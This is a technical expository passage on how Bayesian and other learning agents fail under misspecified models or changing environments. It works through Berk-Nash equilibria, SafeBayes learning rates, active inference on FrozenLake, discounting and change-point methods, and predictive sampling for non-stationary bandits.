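In two further examples, the agent's own choices bias the sample it learns from. In one, a worker is trying to learn how often job offers come, but she can observe this only while unemployed. Suppose that in good times she has a 10% chance of losing her job if employed and a 90% chance of an offer if unemployed. In bad times the figures are 30% and 50%. If good and bad times are equally common, the average chance of an offer is 70%, but just after a firing it is only 60%, because most firings happen in bad times. The worker doesn't know that firings and offers are connected. Her estimate falls between 60% and 70%, so she is too pessimistic and accepts wages she should refuse.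 Accepting more jobs also means that more of her unemployment starts with a firing, which lowers her estimate further. Even if she knew the true average, she would accept too readily, because she overlooks that offers are scarcer after a firing than after a refusal.

Suppose a saver decides each period how much of her income to invest, and her need to spend is high when investments do well. She thinks the two are unrelated. She invests the largest share when she has little need to spend, which is when returns are poor, so she underestimates how much investing more brings in. In equilibrium she underinvests. If the correlation ran the other way, she would overinvest.

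### Beliefs that go round in circles

The agent's behaviour may never settle. Yaw Nyarko showed this in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) for a monopolist with a wrong model of demand. Esponda and Pouzo say that no steady state exists in this case unless the monopolist randomises between prices.

A small example shows how a cycle can arise. At price $x$, a monopolist sells $18-4x$ units on average, plus random noise. She can charge 2, which on average sells 10 units and earns 20, or 4, which sells 2 units and earns 8. She knows that demand is a straight line, but she is certain that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by 2, when it really reduces them by 4. She therefore tries to learn only the line's intercept.

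After charging 2 and selling 10 units, she calculates that she would sell 6 units at a price of 4, earning 24 instead of 20. She raises the price to 4 but sells only 2 units. She then calculates that she would sell 6 units at a price of 2, earning 12 instead of 8, so she lowers the price back to 2.

A long memory doesn't stop the cycle. Periods at the low price suggest a line that starts at 14, and periods at the high price suggest one that starts at 10. She prefers the high price whenever her overall estimate is above 12. Charging it lowers the estimate and charging the low price raises it, so the estimate keeps crossing 12 forever. She charges each price about half the time and earns an average of 14, when she could have earned 20. Planning ahead wouldn't help either, because under her model both prices give equally good information about the line.

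The Berk-Nash equilibrium here is an equal mixture of the two prices, with a belief of exactly 12. It gives the correct long-run frequencies, although at almost every moment the monopolist prefers one price to the other. Esponda and Pouzo interpret such mixtures by adding small random changes to the agent's payoffs, which determine the choice each time.

### Why experimenting can have negative value

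A Berk-Nash equilibrium models a learning agent as if its belief were fixed. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of a sufficiently impatient agent settles, it settles at such an equilibrium. For a patient agent they also need "exhaustive learning", which means the agent expects that no action it could take would change its belief. They need this condition because, in an MDP, a plan can look better to an agent that ignores its own future learning than to one that accounts for it.

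The example uses a well-specified agent, so misspecification isn't the cause. An unknown $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It can take a safe payment of 2/3 and stop, or pay 1/3 to enter a second round, where it chooses between another safe payment of 2/3 and a risky investment. It could also bet directly on the value of $\theta$, but that is worth only 1/2. The second round takes place in room A if $\theta=1$ and in room B if $\theta=0$. The risky investment pays $3(1-\theta)$ in room A and $3\theta$ in room B, so it always pays nothing.

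An agent with a frozen belief would enter room A still thinking $\theta$ was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and would value the investment at 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the second round seems to be worth $-1/3+0.9\times1.5$, or about 1.02, which beats the safe 2/3. A Bayesian agent knows that the room will reveal $\theta$ and that it will then take the safe payment, so it values entry at $-1/3+0.9\times2/3$, or about 0.27, and stays out.

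Esponda and Pouzo define the value of experimentation as the value of the next state to an agent that will update its belief minus its value to one that won't. Here that is 2/3 − 1.5, or about −0.83. The information does no harm, since the frozen agent's value of 1.5 was mistaken. But staying out is a steady state for the Bayesian agent without being a Berk-Nash equilibrium, so the theorem would be false without the extra condition. The problem can't arise in a bandit, where only the agent's belief changes from step to step and the value of experimentation is never negative.

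### Computing the equilibria

Finding these fixed points by hand is impractical in a large MDP. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) turns the definition into an optimisation problem. For a finite list of models, it writes the equilibrium conditions as one system of equations and inequalities and proves that the solutions are exactly the equilibria in which the agent believes a single model. The system combines the flow of states that the agent expects, the flow that actually occurs, and the requirement that the chosen model fit the actual flow at least as well as any other model on the list.

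They also propose a more convenient method, which measures each model's misfit on the data from its own best policy and picks the model with the smallest misfit. The result need not be an equilibrium, although they state without proof that it is. An equilibrium model has to fit the same data better than its rivals do, but this method scores each model on different data. In the cycling example with a noise variance of 1, the smallest misfit is 2, and one way to reach it is to believe in a line that starts at 12 and always charge 4. The data at that price favour a line that starts at 10, so this is not an equilibrium.

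Their numerical test has three states, two actions and four models. Each model mixes the true transition probabilities with 5% to 45% random noise. In each round, a bandit algorithm called EXP3 picks a model, follows a slightly randomised version of its best policy and records the misfit. By the end of 1,500 rounds, it was choosing the least noisy model about 82% of the time. This is an easy case, and the cycling monopolist would be a harder test. Here the least noisy model fits best whatever the agent does, so it hardly matters that the agent's beliefs affect the data it collects.

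Ghosh instead studies how an equilibrium moves when conditions change, for example when effort becomes more costly. This analysis doesn't require computing the equilibrium. Ghosh also derives an upper bound on how much misspecification can reduce an agent's long-run welfare.

### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

In all these cases the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the agent's data. With a rich enough set of hypotheses, even that can fail. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004) for an agent that learns to sort examples into two classes. The agent has an infinite list of classifiers. One good classifier errs on 20% of examples. All the others are bad and, in one version, err on 30%. The bad classifiers are always right on easy examples, which make up 40% of the total,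 and guess at random on the hard ones. The agent's model wrongly assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on any example.

After 100 examples, about 60 of them hard, a given bad classifier has a $2^{-60}$ chance of having made no mistakes. But the list of classifiers is infinite, and one of the first $2^{60}$ or so probably has a perfect record. Because Grünwald and Langford's priors fall off slowly, this classifier has a prior probability of roughly $2^{-60}$, and its perfect record doesn't reduce its posterior weight any further. The good classifier has a substantial prior probability, but with 20 mistakes the likelihood of its record is only about $2^{-72}$. The lucky classifier's posterior probability is therefore higher by a factor of about $2^{12}$, or 4,000.

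More data makes the problem worse, and with 1,000 examples the factor is around $2^{120}$. Each bad classifier's lucky streak eventually ends, but another bad classifier always takes its place. Grünwald and Langford can choose the proportions so that the agent's long-run error rate is almost 36%, when 20% is achievable. Doob's theorem rules out this failure for an agent with a countable list of hypotheses only if the truth is on the list.

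Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. Their agent predicts a number from up to 50 or 100 inputs without knowing how many of them matter. Four do, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Half of the data points have random inputs and noisy outputs, and in the other half every input and output is exactly 0. The model wrongly assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere, but it still contains the true coefficients. The closest hypothesis in Kullback-Leibler divergence is also the one that predicts best, so Berk's result gives no reason to expect poor predictions.

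The points at zero lie exactly on the correct line, yet as data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs. In the version with up to 50 inputs, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until about 100 data points had arrived. The agent was also overconfident in its predictions. It later recovered, but recovery took much longer with up to 100 inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with no limit on the number of inputs the agent might never recover, but they haven't proved this. When the noise really was constant, adding inputs did no harm.

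Bayes' rule favors the large models because they can imitate noise that varies. A model with many uncertain coefficients makes vague predictions when the inputs are large and precise ones when they are all zero. If its noise level is also very low, it gives the points at zero a very high likelihood, which more than offsets its poor predictions elsewhere. No single hypothesis in the class can vary its precision this way, but a mixture of many can. By about 90 data points, the mixture had outpredicted the best single hypothesis by a margin that had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the agent's prior. The agent still estimated the line badly, even though it assigned high probability to the data.

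### Giving the data less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,P(\theta).$$

At $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. At $\eta=1/2$, ten observations count as five. In the classification example, halving the rate raises the good classifier's factor from $2^{-72}$ to $2^{-36}$. The lucky classifier's factor stays at $2^{-60}$, because its likelihood was already 1 and the rate doesn't change the prior, so the good classifier now has the higher posterior weight.

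The right rate depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen found that putting a prior on $\eta$, or picking the value that makes the data most probable, leaves the rate too high, since the high probability of the data was the problem to begin with. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of rates. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected loss of predicting each new point with a single hypothesis drawn from the current posterior. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. SafeBayes then chooses the rate with the smallest total expected loss.

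Predicting with a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior loses the benefit of averaging over hypotheses. If an agent is split evenly between the hypotheses that a coin lands heads 20% of the time and 80% of the time, its mixture gives heads a probability of one half, for a log loss of 0.69. A hypothesis drawn at random has an expected log loss of 0.92. This gap closes when the posterior concentrates, so a persistent gap is a warning of misspecification, and it makes SafeBayes choose a lower learning rate.

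In the regression experiments, most versions of SafeBayes did far better than Bayes when the noise varied and nearly as well when it didn't. Adding more inputs hardly affected them. The main theorem doesn't cover these regressions, because it requires that no observation favour one hypothesis over another by more than a fixed factor. It also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one. The method is slow, because with the 25 rates used in the main experiment, 100 data points require 2,500 posteriors.

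Lower learning rates also seem to help on real data. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied SafeBayes to models that represent the members of a network as points in space, and the best rate was below 1 for every real network tested. This suggests misspecification but doesn't establish it, because Grünwald and van Ommen found that a lower rate can also help when the model is correct and the prior is much too wide.

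*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) points out a more serious limit, which is that the learning rate affects how fast the posterior concentrates but not where. At half the rate, the agent with the 60% coin takes 200 tosses instead of 100 to become equally sure of the 80% hypothesis, and then it accepts the same losing bet. The monopolist still has no hypothesis in which sales come in runs. SafeBayes helps when the class contains a good hypothesis that the posterior fails to reach. If the closest hypothesis recommends bad actions, the designer has to enlarge the class or change the decision rule, as infra-Bayesianism does by planning for whole sets of environments.

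There is no agreed way to set the rate either. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin, in which none of the leading methods coped with severe misspecification in every case. For neural networks, predictions often improve when the rate is instead raised above 1, which sharpens the posterior.

All of these experiments used passive data. An agent that acts would learn more slowly at a lower rate. At half the rate, the agent that started at 999 to 1 in favour of the wrong slot machine would need about 27 pulls to reach even odds, instead of 14.

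## Why does a changing world defeat an agent that assumes a fixed one?

An agent that assumes a fixed world gives every observation the same weight, however old it is. This is correct while the world stays fixed, because an old observation is as informative about the present as a new one. After the world changes, the old observations describe how it used to be, but the agent still pools them with the new ones.

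Suppose an arm succeeds 100 times in a row and then fails every time. After the successes, an agent that started from Beta(1,1) has reached Beta(101,1), with a mean of 0.99. Each failure adds 1 to the second pseudo-count, but nothing reduces the first. After three failures the estimate is still 0.96, and it takes 101 failures to bring it below one half. If the agent knows of another arm that succeeds 60% of the time, it pulls the failing arm 67 times before switching. The time needed to recover grows in proportion to the time the agent spent being right, so after 1,000 successes it would take 1,001 failures to bring the estimate below one half.

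The agent also becomes confident in a reward rate that the arm never had. When its estimate reaches one half, its belief is Beta(101,102), with a standard deviation of 0.035, so it is nearly certain that the arm gives a reward between 43% and 57% of the time. In fact, the arm gave a reward on every pull at first and later stopped giving any.

*BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) traces this overconfidence to the law of total variance, which implies that new data narrow a posterior on average. The paper says this holds whatever the data look like, which is too strong, because the average is over the data the agent itself predicts. For example, the first failure after 100 successes widens the posterior from a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.014. The problem is worse in other models. An agent that estimates the mean of a bell curve with known variance becomes more certain after every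 observation, by an amount that doesn't depend on what it sees.

In a simulation by Nassar and colleagues, a success rate rose and fell between 0.2 and 0.8 every 100 steps, and the agent saw 15 outcomes per step. Using ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent settled on the average rate and grew steadily more certain of it. After ten cycles it has seen 15,000 outcomes, enough to shrink the standard deviation of its estimate to about 0.004, although the estimate is usually wrong by much more than that.

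### Allowing for a change

The agent now has a model with two hidden contexts. In the good context the arm gives a reward 90% of the time, and in the bad one 10%. Before each pull, the context switches with probability 0.01, the change rate. The agent can track the context with the belief update for POMDPs.

Suppose the agent is certain that the context is good. Before the next pull, it gives the bad context a probability of 1%, because a switch may have just happened. A failure is nine times as likely in the bad context, so one failure raises that probability to about 8%. A second raises it to 48% and a third to 89%. The agent now gives the next pull a 19% chance of success, while the agent that only counts would still estimate 96%.

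This agent adapts quickly because its change rate is positive, not because it has only two hypotheses. If the change rate were zero, 100 successes would produce odds of $9^{100}$ to 1 in favour of the good context, and the agent would need 100 failures to get back to even odds. With its positive change rate, the agent gives the bad context a probability of at least 1% on the next pull, however many successes it has seen, so the odds against the bad context are never more than 99 to 1. Three failures multiply the odds in favour of the bad context by 729, which is enough to make it the more likely one.

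The drawback is that, while the context stays good, any three consecutive pulls have a 0.1% chance of all failing, which would lead the agent to wrongly conclude that the context has changed.

### The frozen lake

*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of agent on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem. The lake is a three-by-three grid of cells, numbered 1 to 9 row by row. The agent starts at cell 1 and has to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The frisbee is at either cell 6 or cell 8, and the hole is at the other. Both cells are three moves from the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either cell or has made 15 moves, and it scores 100 if the agent has found the frisbee.

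In the fixed world, the frisbee stayed at cell 6 for all 500 episodes. In the changing world, it started at cell 6, but Sajid and colleagues swapped it with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. They ran each agent 200 times in each world. Their results table labels the fixed world "deterministic" and the changing world "stochastic", but their text shows that the difference is whether the frisbee moves.

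There were three main agents.

- The Bayesian reinforcement learning agent had Beta priors, with pseudo-counts starting at 1, on the transitions and on where the reward was. In each episode it drew 50 environments from its posterior, solved each one and acted on the average of the resulting values.
- The Q-learning agent had no model. It kept a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each cell and made a random move 10% of the time.
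- The active inference agent had a model with 18 hidden states, one for each combination of nine cells and two contexts. In one context the frisbee was at 8 and the hole at 6, and in the other the reverse.

The other two variants were a Q-learner that gradually stopped making random moves and an active inference agent with no preference between the frisbee and the hole.

| Agent | Fixed world | Changing world |
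|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

In the fixed world, active inference and Bayesian reinforcement learning both learned the task within ten episodes. In the changing world, every agent with a preference fell to a score of 0 at the first swap. The active inference agent recovered one episode after every swap. Losing five episodes out of 500 lowered its score by 1 point, which is almost the whole difference between its scores in the two worlds. The reinforcement learners took about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap. The Bayesian agent then took longer to recover after each further swap, which Sajid and colleagues attribute to its accumulated pseudo-counts.

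The frisbee was at cell 8 in 260 of the 500 episodes, so an agent that always went there would have scored 52, only 12 points below the score of 64.

A simplified agent shows how accumulated counts slow adaptation. Suppose it keeps one Beta distribution for each of the two cells, always goes to the one with the higher estimate, and starts with cell 6. It succeeds there 20 times, then fails for 21 episodes after the first swap. It then succeeds 79 times at cell 8. The second swap is too short to make it switch cells, so it fails all 20 episodes until the frisbee comes back. By episode 251 its counts for cell 8 are 190 for success and 21 for failure, and it fails 179 times before it tries cell 6 again. It loses only 23 episodes to the last swap, because by then its records for the two cells have a similar mix of successes and failures. In all it loses 243 episodes and scores 51. The real Bayesian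 agent lost about 178, so it was less rigid but had the same difficulty.

Pseudo-counts can't be the only cause of poor scores in the changing world, because the Q-learner has none. Its learning rate was fixed at 0.5, so each new result counts for half of the updated estimate, and five failures wipe out 97% of an old value. Yet it scored only 1.7 points more than the Bayesian agent, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. It probably struggled to find the new goal, since nine in ten of its moves followed its current estimates. The Bayesian agent may have had the same problem. Sajid and colleagues describe its method as Thompson sampling, but it averages over 50 draws, which removes most of the randomness that makes Thompson sampling explore.

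### Active inference and expected free energy

Karl Friston and others developed active inference in neuroscience as a theory of how brains perceive and act. The agent has a model of how hidden states produce its observations. It perceives by adjusting an approximate posterior over the hidden states to minimise variational free energy, which is smallest when the approximation equals the exact posterior. This is ordinary approximate Bayesian inference. Active inference differs from reinforcement learning in how the agent chooses actions.

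Instead of a reward function, the agent has a distribution $\tilde P(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy,

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\big)\big].$$

Here $Q(s\mid a)$ is the agent's prediction of the hidden state if it takes action $a$, and $Q(s\mid o,a)$ is that prediction after observing $o$. The first term, often called pragmatic value, favours actions that lead to preferred observations. The logarithm in this term acts as a reward. The second term, epistemic value, favours actions likely to change the agent's beliefs. It is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the updated belief and the earlier one, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

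Unlike the Bayes-optimal policy, expected free energy assigns value to information in itself. The agent without preferences therefore went to the frisbee and the hole equally often, since either one reveals the context, and it scored 50.

### Is it the model or the objective?

Sajid and colleagues present the result as an advantage of active inference. But their two agents differed both in what they tried to achieve and in what they assumed about the world. The designers gave the active inference agent a model with two possible arrangements and a hidden variable for the current one. The Bayesian agent's model also placed the frisbee at cell 6 or 8, but it treated the location as a fixed fact to learn. After a swap, the active inference agent could infer the change of state from one bad episode, while the Bayesian agent needed enough new observations to outweigh its earlier counts.

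Expected free energy can't explain the gap. Sajid and colleagues set the preferences to +4 nats for the frisbee and −4 for the hole. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the frisbee is at cell 6. Going there has a pragmatic value of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2, and going to cell 8 has a pragmatic value of −3.2. Both trips reveal the context completely, so both have an epistemic value of 0.33. The agent therefore chooses between the cells exactly as a reward maximiser with the same beliefs would. Epistemic value could matter only in deciding whether to go to either cell or stay on the ice.

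A reward-maximising agent with the same two contexts and a small change rate would therefore also go to the other cell after a single fall. It would lose about five episodes to the swaps and score about 99. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about hidden contexts might perform similarly, but they leave the comparison to future work.

Their other results support the same conclusion. In the fixed world, they tried several reward schemes and translated each into preferences for the active inference agent. With a reward of 100 for the frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian agent scored 99.77 and the active inference agent 99.52, and both took about three moves. When only the hole had a value, both agents avoided cells 6 and 8 until time ran out. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference has often performed about as well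 as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks.

The theory also suggests that the objectives are closely related. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares expected free energy with the Bayes-optimal policy for the same model. Standard active inference evaluates a sequence of actions as if the agent would not update its beliefs as it acts. Planning in the mean MDP makes the same simplification, and the epistemic term compensates for it much as an exploration bonus does.

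Wei bounds the resulting loss. With discount factor $\gamma$ and a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$, adding the epistemic term shrinks the part of the bound due to ignoring future information by a fraction $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma R_{\max})$. For $R_{\max}=1$, that is 11% when $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% when $\gamma=0.99$. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the loss, these percentages don't show how much the term helps in practice. The theorem also assumes that every step brings at least 2 nats of information. An observation can give at most 0.69 nats about which of two equally likely contexts is the true one, so the theorem doesn't cover the frozen lake.

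*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) gives more exact results but under stronger assumptions, namely known transition probabilities, exact inference and preferences so sharp that they outweigh any information gain. Under these assumptions, standard active inference maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not over longer horizons. Sophisticated active inference, in which the agent also plans for its own future belief updates, maximises reward over any finite horizon. *Decision, Inference, and Information* also derives a link between active inference and a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

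To find out what the objective contributes, one has to hold the model constant. Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, did this with three agents that all learned in the same way. After each pull, the shared rule estimates the probability that the arms have just changed and moves the pseudo-counts part of the way back to the prior accordingly. All three agents knew the change rate, and they differed only in how they chose an arm. One used Thompson sampling but never let a sample fall below the arm's mean. One, called Bayesian UCB, judged each arm by a high percentile of its posterior. The third minimised an approximation to expected free energy, which in a bandit means choosing the arm with the largest value of

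$$2\lambda\mu + \frac{1}{2\nu},$$

where $\mu$ is the arm's estimated success rate, $\nu$ is its total pseudo-count and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference for reward.

Dividing by $2\lambda$ turns this into the estimated rate plus $1/(4\lambda\nu)$, which is almost the same as the bonus in Kolter and Ng's BEB. In this setting, active inference therefore amounts to a known method of Bayesian exploration and shares the weakness that Kolter and Ng proved for such bonuses. In fixed bandits with 10 to 80 arms, where one arm gave a reward slightly more often than the rest, active inference did better than its rivals at first. With ten arms, its lead lasted about 10,000 steps. After that, its regret grew faster because some of the 1,000 simulated agents had permanently settled on a wrong arm.

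In the switching bandits, the best arm changed with a probability between 0.005 and 0.04 at each step. When the best arm succeeded 60% of the time and the others 50%, active inference had the lowest regret for every number of arms and every change rate, though its lead shrank as the problem got harder. In another version, each change redrew every arm's success rate at random. Active inference did best on the harder problems in this version, but with ten arms and the lowest change rate, Bayesian UCB beat approximate active inference and matched the exact form.

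The objective can therefore make a difference when there are many arms to search and the search has to start again after each change. The size of that difference is harder to tell, because Marković and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by looking at how regret depended on it in the same kinds of bandit (0.1 for the fixed ones and 0.5 for the switching ones), while the other two methods had no such setting. Bayesian UCB may also have been at a disadvantage, since its percentile rises with time and reaches 99.98 by step 5,000. That suits a fixed world, where the agent should need less and less exploration, but makes less sense when the evidence keeps going out of date.

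With a suitable model, all three agents coped with change, in that their regret per step levelled off. None of them recovered more slowly each time, as the Bayesian agent did on the lake. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* supports the same reading using active inference. In a task where the context changed at random from trial to trial, an agent that sought information about the current context checked a cue at the start of every trial and earned the most. An agent that sought information about fixed reward probabilities did badly, because nothing it learned in one trial applied to the next.

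### A changing world as a fixed one with a hidden state

All the probabilities in the two-context model are fixed. The context switches, but the probability of a switch is always 0.01, and each context's payout rate never changes. Once the context is part of the state, the world is an ordinary POMDP with fixed rules, and an agent whose hypothesis class includes that POMDP is well-specified again.

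Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, write a wide range of methods in this form. At each step $t$ the model has the product

$$p(y_t\mid\theta_t)\;p(\theta_t\mid\theta_{t-1},\psi_t)\;p(\psi_t\mid\psi_{t-1}).$$

The first factor gives the probability of the observation $y_t$ under the current parameters $\theta_t$, such as an arm's present success rate. The second describes how the parameters change, and the third describes a hidden variable $\psi_t$ that controls this change. In the two-context model, $\psi_t$ is the context, but it can instead be the run length, the number of steps since the last change. When the run length returns to zero, the model draws new parameters from the original prior.

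The choice of hidden variable depends on how the world changes. A short list of contexts suits a world that keeps returning to the same few conditions, as the lake does, while run lengths suit a world in which every change brings something new. If the designer doesn't know the change rate, the hidden variable can also include the number of changes so far, which lets the agent estimate the rate. The choice also affects the amount of computation. A list of $K$ contexts always needs $K$ probabilities, whereas the number of possible run lengths grows by one at every step. If the model allows any subset of past observations to be relevant to the present, the number of possibilities doubles at every step.

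A hidden-state model can still be misspecified. If an arm modeled as paying out 90% of the time in one context and 10% in another moves to a rate of 50%, none of the agent's hypotheses is correct. The designer has allowed the payout rates to change but still assumes that the rules by which they change are fixed.

### Three ways of forgetting

Tracking every possible history of changes is expensive, so many methods approximate it by giving old observations less weight. Nassar and colleagues put them all into one formula,

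$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_j p(D_j\mid\theta)^{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of observation $j$. Bayes' rule for a fixed world sets every weight to 1. The learning rate in SafeBayes lowers all the weights equally, so it doesn't favour recent data. Methods for changing worlds make the weight depend on when the agent made the observation.

Discounting gradually lowers the weight of old observations. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) describes discounted Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent multiplies every arm's success and failure counts by a factor $\delta$ slightly below 1, then adds the new result to the counts of the arm it pulled. With $\delta=0.99$, an arm's counts can never add up to more than 100. A sliding window instead gives full weight to the latest observations and drops the rest.

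Change-point detection estimates when the last change happened and discards the data from before it. Suppose the change rate is 0.01 and an arm fails twice after 100 successes. If nothing has changed, the probability of those failures is (1/102)(2/103), or 0.0002. If the arm was reset to a flat prior just before them, the probability is 1/3. After accounting for the low change rate, a reset at that point is still about 18 times as likely as no change.

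The table gives the number of consecutive failures that each method needs before its estimate falls below one half.

| Method | Weight on past data | After 100 successes | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for a fixed world | Always 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Discounting, $\delta=0.99$ | Falls by 1% per step | 49 | 69 |
| Sliding window of 50 | 1 inside the window, 0 outside | 26 | 26 |
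| Change-point detection, rate 0.01 | 1 since the last probable change | 2 | 2 |

Faster forgetting makes the agent's estimates noisier when the world isn't changing. With $\delta=0.9$, the discounting agent would need only seven failures, but its estimate for an arm that steadily pays 60% would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so it could never reliably tell that arm from one that pays 50%. With $\delta=0.99$, the standard deviation is about 0.035. Windows involve the same tradeoff because they also forget at a fixed rate, regardless of what the agent sees.

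Change-point detection responds to how surprising the data are. If the arm had succeeded 90 times and failed 10 times, two more failures would be unremarkable, and no change would be nearly four times as likely as a reset. In the simulation with the rising and falling success rate, change-point detection followed the rate well but with a slight delay. It also starts from scratch after each change, even when the world has returned to a condition the agent has seen before. Nassar and colleagues' own method searches past observations for those that best predict the latest ones and gives weight only to those. It tracked the rate without the delay, though its estimates were less smooth unless the researchers added a penalty for relying on too much of the past. Duran-Martin and colleagues propose a different combination, which moves the belief partway back to the prior when the evidence for a change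 is weak and resets it completely when the evidence is strong.

In a bandit, it also matters which arms' past results the agent discounts. An earlier method discounted only those of the arm the agent had just pulled. Raj and Kalyani point out that this fails if the best arm's rewards don't change while a neglected arm improves and overtakes it. The agent keeps getting the results it expects from the arm that used to be best, and it never becomes less confident in its low estimate of the other arm.

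Discounting every arm avoids this. Suppose a neglected arm has 30 successes and 70 failures. After 200 steps without a pull at $\delta=0.99$, its estimate has barely moved, from 0.30 to 0.33, but the standard deviation has grown from 0.05 to 0.12. A Thompson sampler will occasionally draw a high value for that arm and try it again. Knowing the change rate does not settle how often it should do so.

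## Is it enough to know that the world changes?

An agent can know exactly how its world changes, compute the exact posterior at every step, and still lose a quarter of its reward. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows this with a game of two coins. Heads pays a dollar and tails pays nothing. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After each step, with probability 0.99, the dealer swaps the second coin for a new one from the bag. The player knows these rules but can't see the swaps.

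One toss of the second coin reveals which kind it is, but the player can hardly ever use this information. After it lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is only 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The best strategy is always to toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a step.

A Thompson sampler draws a possible state of the second coin from its posterior. Because a swap is almost certain, there is a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 that the draw is a coin that always lands heads. Such a coin would earn a cent more per toss than the first one, so the agent tosses the second coin on about half of all steps. On those steps it earns at most 50.5 cents on average. Its overall average is at most 0.495 × 0.505 + 0.505 × 0.99, just under 75 cents.

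If the dealer never swapped the coin, this exploration would make sense. One toss would cost 49 cents on average and settle the question for good. Half the time it would gain the agent a cent on every later step, so the expected gain would cover the cost after 98 steps. With the swaps, the agent keeps spending money on information that is out of date before it can be used. The agent ignores what Liu and colleagues call the durability of information, meaning how much an observation made now affects predictions of later rewards.

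The Bayes-optimal policy for the same prior never tosses the second coin, because no result could raise that coin's expected payoff above 50.5 cents. The agent's beliefs are therefore not the problem. If the goal is to maximize the long-run average payoff, tossing the second coin is worthwhile only when the dealer swaps it less often than about once in 99 steps.

With more coins, a Thompson sampler can miss almost all the reward it could earn. Another version of the game has many coins like the second one, and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. Each of these coins has about a 1% chance of looking perfect in the agent's draw, and with enough of them, one nearly always does. The agent earns at most 38 cents a step with 100 such coins and at most 2 cents with 1,000, while the first coin still pays 99 cents.

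Windowed and discounted versions of Thompson sampling have the same fault because they change only how the agent estimates an arm's current payout rate. The agent still chooses an arm because it might be the best one now, even when what it learns about the arm will soon be out of date. Liu and colleagues say that these variants perform much like exact Thompson sampling, but the size of the loss depends on the prior. A discounting agent with a flat Beta(1,1) prior for the second coin draws a rate above 0.99 at most about 1% of the time, so it loses only about half a cent a step. It does better here than the exact Thompson sampler because its prior wrongly gives very little weight to coins that always land heads.

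### Drawing a future

Liu and colleagues' remedy, predictive sampling, changes what the agent draws. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws a complete sequence of future rewards for every arm from its posterior, starting with the next step.
2. It treats that sequence as true and calculates what each arm should pay now, given the sequence and everything it has observed.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest calculated payoff.

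In the two-coin game, suppose the agent draws a future in which the second coin lands heads on the next step. This outcome is only weak evidence about the present coin, because the dealer will probably have swapped it by then. The calculated chance of heads now is about 0.505, or 0.51 if the coin also landed heads on the previous step. Both are far below 0.99, so the agent always tosses the first coin.

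In a fixed world, predictive sampling is identical to Thompson sampling, because an endless sequence of rewards would reveal each arm's mean reward exactly. In a changing world, it explores less the sooner information goes out of date. Liu and colleagues calculate this effect for arms whose mean reward drifts around a long-run average, keeping a fraction $\gamma$ of its deviation from one step to the next. Suppose the agent has never tried an arm, and that the mean reward and the noise in each observation both have a standard deviation of 1. A Thompson sampler draws its estimate with a standard deviation of 1 whatever the value of $\gamma$. Under predictive sampling, the standard deviation is 0.75 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.07 for $\gamma=0.1$.

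Predictive sampling is still a shortcut, and it can explore too much. In the two-coin game, it starts trying the second coin once the dealer swaps it less than about once in 50 steps, although this isn't worthwhile until swaps are rarer than about once in 100 steps. It can also completely ignore how long information stays useful. Liu and colleagues give the example of an arm whose reward always equals its mean, which changes every $\tau$ steps. On most steps, the next reward is the same as the current one, so predictive sampling and Thompson sampling behave alike whatever $\tau$ is.

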